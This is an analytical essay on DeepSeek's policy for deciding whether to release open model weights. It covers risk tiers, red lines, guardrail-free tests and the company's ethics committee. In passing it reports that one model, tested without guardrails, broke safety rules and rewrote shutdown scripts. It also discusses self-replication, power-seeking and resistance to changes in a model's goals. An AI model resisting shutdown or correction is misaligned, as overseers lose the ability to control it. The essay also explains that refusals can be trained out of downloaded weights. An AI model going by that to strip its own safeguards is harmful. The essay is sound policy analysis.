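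None of this applies to shutdown resistance, which tampering might either increase or reduce. Training a model to obey every request might make it accept shutdown more readily, or might weaken whatever restraint it had. Only a test on an altered copy could show which effect it has.

Such tests are feasible. Tse and colleagues cite work from August 2025 in which OpenAI researchers adapted an open-weight model for biological and cyber misuse and compared it with other open and closed models to estimate how much danger a release would add. A Chinese developer could do the same before releasing a model. It would need people who know enough about biology and hacking to judge the results, and it would have to guard the altered copy carefully because criminals could use it.

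Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that compares models from leading developers around the world. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduced the platform's first results, for the third quarter of 2025, which showed risk rising over a year in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stalled. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may be due to a new version of the platform, launched in July.

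## DeepSeek's release policy (December 2026): separate approval for open weights

DeepSeek now decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. It set out this policy in a 12-page "AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary", posted on its website on 3 December 2026. "Systemic" risks are those with very wide consequences. DeepSeek said a growing body of research suggests the most advanced models may already pose them, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). China's binding rules did not require the company to write such a policy.

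观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had taken the document off the site by 4 December, and relies on copies that other people had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal, so DeepSeek may be revising the text or may regret publishing it. ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current on 5 December and did not mention the removal. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) notes that the document was only the public summary of an internal framework.

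### Why the two channels need separate approval

DeepSeek assesses open-weight releases separately from its chatbot and API because downloaded weights come without the filters around those services. A model it has cleared for the chatbot does not automatically qualify for open release. China's rules on AI services, by contrast, require a filing for the chatbot and nothing for the weights.

The assessments cover four risk areas. According to 观察者网, "cyberattacks" refers to a model's ability to carry out large-scale attacks. The weapons risk is that a model makes it easier to design, develop, acquire, release, spread or use chemical or biological weapons. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people or highly influential decision-makers. The last area is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. 赵 says this includes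 self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

These areas omit some misuse on TC260's lists, including nuclear weapons and ordinary fraud. A ransomware attack on one hospital may not count as large-scale, although a model that can carry out one such attack can probably carry out many.

In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question is useful for a chatbot. 第一财经's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to from one that does deceive them.

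A model's tendencies are less reassuring once its weights are public, because anyone with a copy can train new ones into it. A ransomware writer who is willing to retrain a model will care mostly about how well it programs. For deliberate misuse of open weights, a model's capabilities should therefore count for much more than its tendencies. Tendencies still matter for loss of control, since an honest company may run the model as an agent without changing it.

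### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models available through an API. It does this separately for each risk area and ignores overall rankings, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. A model with mediocre average scores could still be unusually good at breaking into networks.

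| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, mitigation, guardrail-free tests, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

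Unlike the tiers, which are relative, the red lines are meant to be fixed. DeepSeek took the red lines from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 counts five in the four areas, defined by where people use the model, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do. A red-line analysis estimates how close a model comes to one of these limits.

DeepSeek also assesses each harm and records its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk (程, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

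### A model that is strong only at hacking

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is behind the leading closed models in every area. It is better than all its open-weight rivals at cyberattacks, but weaker than them in biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The model is L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else.

The L2 result governs the release of the weights. DeepSeek does not average results across areas, so a model's weakness in biology cannot offset its strength in hacking.

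DeepSeek would begin with a red-line analysis of the model's hacking ability. It might find, for example, that the model lets an unskilled criminal break into a small firm's network but gives little help against a well-defended bank. The company would then have to apply its mitigation measures strictly and prioritize those that still work after release. This would be difficult because the model is dangerous for hacking, and filtering the training data works much less well for hacking than for biology.

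DeepSeek must next test the model without the filters that run on its servers. It must also consider releasing the model in stages, as Z.AI did when it gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before publishing the weights, but a staged release is optional. Finally, the ethics committee must explicitly approve the release.

The online version needs its own assessment. 程's wording suggests that an L2 model also needs the red-line analysis and committee approval for online release, while the other accounts mention the committee only for open weights. Either way, the online version should be easier to clear, because DeepSeek can filter its answers and close accounts. If the committee rejected the open release, DeepSeek could still sell API access.

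DeepSeek's current leading model would probably have avoided all the extra steps. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 had lower dangerous abilities than the best open and closed models in every area it tested, which would place it in L1 throughout. But *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026) reports that the evaluators also warned that lower dangerous ability does not mean lower risk in deployment. The evaluators had found that the model broke safety rules far more often without guardrails. The L1 tier depends on much the same inference from lower ability to lower risk that they warned against.

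### What the guardrail-free tests leave out

Accounts of the policy differ on which models must be tested without guardrails. 程 lists this test as a condition for L2, whereas 赵, TechNode and 观察者网 report that every candidate for open release must undergo it. The broader requirement seems more likely, because L1 models also reach users without DeepSeek's filters.

The tests do not appear to cover copies whose safety training someone has removed. 赵 explains that DeepSeek repeats its evaluation with the service-layer protections switched off, to approximate the model outsiders receive. ChinaTechNews also describes the removal of external guardrails. None of the accounts mentions retraining the model until it stops refusing. DeepSeek might do this as part of a red-line analysis, since a serious attacker would, but it has not publicly committed to it.

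The tests therefore show how a model behaves as downloaded. That is useful to a hospital that plans to run the model unchanged, but a ransomware writer's copy may behave quite differently after a night of retraining. TC260 had warned in Framework 3.0 in September that people could remove an open model's safeguards, and DeepSeek's tests address only part of that problem.

Leaving out altered copies could also put a model in the wrong tier. Suppose the strongest open-weight model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and DeepSeek's new model completes 35 and refuses another 15. DeepSeek would classify the new model as L1. If someone trained the refusals away and the model completed ten of those 15 tasks, its score would rise to 45, which is L2. Refusals can only lower a score, so a model that refuses often may be rated too low unless the testers correct for this or the models it is compared with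 refuse just as often.

### Which protections last after release

The L2 condition that prioritizes lasting measures may be the most valuable part of the policy for open weights, but few of the measures 程 lists would restrain a criminal who has downloaded the model.

DeepSeek filters its training data, trains the model to behave safely and adds filters on its servers. Only the data filtering has much lasting effect on a downloaded copy, and 程 does not specify whether it targets information about weapons.

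For open-weight releases, DeepSeek also publishes a model card that describes the model and its limits, and sometimes a technical report. These help honest companies use the model safely. After releasing a model, DeepSeek follows public reports and research about it and accepts complaints through a published contact. If a security firm reported that a gang was using the model, DeepSeek could learn from this before its next release but could not recall the gang's copy.

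DeepSeek also intends its licences and terms of use to cover the harms in all four areas, but it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the material for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. To forbid cyberattacks or weapons work, DeepSeek would have to add separate terms or choose another licence. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek is keeping the MIT licence. New terms might deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but would be unlikely to deter a criminal who is already breaking more serious laws.

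This leaves few lasting protections, apart from keeping the weights private, for a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack. DeepSeek's policy allows for withholding them, which makes it stricter than China's binding rules.

### A yardstick that moves

Because the tiers are relative, a model can move to a lower tier without becoming any safer. The British and American tests of July 2026 show how this could happen. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, the set of hacking tasks, which was the best result of any open-weight model. Kimi K3 scored 32%, so GLM-5.2 lost first place once Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's full weights, which Jamestown Foundation dates to 27 July.

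If DeepSeek's policy had existed then and had used this benchmark, a DeepSeek model that scored 28% would have dropped from L2 on 26 July to L1 the next day, with no change in its hacking ability. It would no longer have needed a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

A reasonable argument for this is that a criminal who wanted the best open model for hacking could already have downloaded Kimi K3, so a slightly weaker alternative would have added little danger. Keeping the model private would have protected almost nobody, and DeepSeek would have lost users.

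The argument is less convincing if the weaker model is much smaller or cheaper to run. A gang that cannot afford the hardware for Kimi K3 may easily run a model that is nearly as good and fits on one machine. TechNode and the other accounts describe a comparison of abilities but do not mention the cost of running the model.

Small additions can also become large over many releases. DeepSeek's record of cumulative contributions might help it notice this, and its promise not to release models with unacceptable remaining risk presumably applies to L1 models too. But nobody has to compare an L1 model with the red lines, so the company could miss a danger that built up gradually.

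The boundary between L2 and L3 moves too. Whenever an American company releases a more capable closed model, a DeepSeek model that was L3 may become L2. This makes little sense as a way to limit misuse, because the release of a closed model does not make the same abilities safer in a downloadable file.

Rapid American progress would loosen DeepSeek's policy, and a slowdown in the United States would make it stricter. 第一财经 reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to give itself more time to work on safety. If American companies paused for longer and DeepSeek kept improving, DeepSeek would reach L3 sooner and face the policy's strictest condition.

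Fixed limits would avoid this. For example, DeepSeek could require a red-line analysis for any model that completes a simulated attack on a company network without help. Such limits can become outdated as defences improve or as models learn to pass a particular test, and a comparison with rival open models needs less updating. But DeepSeek could use both, requiring further analysis of any model that outperforms its open rivals or exceeds a fixed limit.

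### Who judges the margin

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Members come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts when necessary.

Lawyers and security staff can raise objections that engineers might miss. However, the product team has an interest in releasing models, and everyone on the committee depends on the same company. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases. That should make it harder for a product manager to demand a better test result, but it does not give anyone outside the company a vote.

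The committee also has a great deal of discretion. DeepSeek relies on its experts' judgement rather than numerical limits to decide whether the margin is "sufficient", so two careful committees could reach opposite decisions from the same test results. 程 regards measuring this margin as an unsolved problem for the whole industry.

DeepSeek will publish only part of its reasoning for releasing a model. It promises to state in each model card that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the results and explain why it released the model. The card will also describe the training data, intended uses and known limits. This is a clear improvement on V3.2, released a year earlier, whose documentation did not mention pre-release safety tests.

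DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full margin analyses. A card might report that an L3 model was safely below the red line for cyberattacks without showing how many attacks succeeded in testing or what the company assumed about the attacker, so readers could not tell how wide the margin was.

DeepSeek has good reason to keep some details private, because a full description of how a model helped testers with a dangerous pathogen could help someone make a weapon. An outside evaluator could still check the analysis in confidence. DeepSeek had just paid Concordia AI for an independent assessment, so it knows how to arrange one, but none of the accounts mentions a requirement to get one before an L3 release.

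A hospital that sued over an attack might ask to see the internal records, and judges could treat a careless analysis as evidence of fault. Otherwise, the policy depends on DeepSeek's willingness to follow it. 第一财经 cautions that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### DeepSeek's argument for staying open

DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. According to 赵, it does not regard openness itself as a risk, and wants to manage the risks of releasing open weights while preserving their value. It expects openness to bring outside inspection of its models, as well as faster academic research and economic innovation.

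The company also argues that open models help defenders. According to 程, local copies keep sensitive data under local control, and customisable defences reduce dependence on any single point of failure. A hospital's security team could use its own copy during an attack even if an online provider failed or closed the hospital's account. ChinaTechNews adds that the open-source community can build new safety tools with open models.

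The reasoning behind the tiers also applies to these benefits. If an L1 model adds little danger because a stronger one is already available, it probably adds little to research or defence for the same reason. A model that is well ahead of its open rivals could add a lot to both. The defensive case for publishing weights is therefore strongest at L2 and L3, where the danger is also greatest.

A staged release would be a sensible response because security teams could use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers got it. Researchers could study the weights under contract, although one leak would end the restriction. DeepSeek would have a stronger case if it made staged release the normal procedure for models that are unusually good at hacking, rather than just something to consider.

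Outside China, the policy may mean that DeepSeek's best models are available only online, and that people who run models locally have to rely on older or less dangerous versions. ChinaTechNews also expects that organisations covered by the EU's AI Act may still have to test downloaded models themselves before using them in high-risk applications.

### What DeepSeek said before

DeepSeek had strong open models well before it had a public policy on their misuse. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in January 2025 that the company had published a reasoning model to rival OpenAI's o1, and that concern about risk was growing as such abilities grew.

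DeepSeek's earlier public statements treated misuse mainly as something to explain to users. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, the company describes its commitment to open source and says that understanding how the models work will help people avoid the risks of "improper use". Chow reports in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the company warned of both "hallucination" and "abuse". Such explanations help a student who trusts a wrong answer, but they don't deter a fraudster, who already knows that he is misusing the model.

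DeepSeek also seems to have privately completed an evaluation of more serious dangers, known as frontier risks. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, cites unnamed sources of the *South China Morning Post* for this. The company did not publish the results, and nobody outside it could establish what the evaluation covered or when it took place. Chang and Hsiao link this secrecy to the Chinese authorities' caution, which encourages companies to keep information about AI risks confidential.

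Weaker evidence suggests that DeepSeek has supported outside checks. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes technology news, describes a paper in which DeepSeek and Alibaba call for independent verification and more transparency from leading AI companies, and warn that exemptions for open-source AI could create risks. If this description is accurate, DeepSeek's policy falls short of the company's own recommendation, because its own staff judge the safety margin.

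The policy and the Concordia AI assessment were still a considerable change for DeepSeek. Within about a week, it let an outside group publish unflattering test results and announced conditions under which it would withhold weights. The policy was removed from its website the next day, which looks more like the company's earlier behavior, though there may be an ordinary explanation.

### Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI

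None of DeepSeek's three main Chinese rivals in open models appears to have published a comparable policy by early December 2026. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy has been described as the first in China written specifically for open-weight releases.

Z.AI comes closest, having released GLM-5.3 in stages and helped Concordia AI write the November guide. The guide is in some ways more demanding than DeepSeek's policy because it calls for tests on altered copies. But it makes recommendations for developers in general and does not commit Z.AI to withholding its next model if the tests go badly.

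Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online for eleven days before uploading the weights, which gave defenders a few days to study the British and American test results. But it had set a deadline for the release before those results came out, and it met that deadline. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

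Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, most likely for commercial reasons, and has published many others. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek posted its policy, TechNode reported that Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a fairly small model.

These companies' decisions affect how strict DeepSeek's policy is in practice, because their models help set the boundary between L1 and L2. If Moonshot published the weights of a model far better at hacking than any earlier open model, DeepSeek could publish one almost as good after only a standard assessment.
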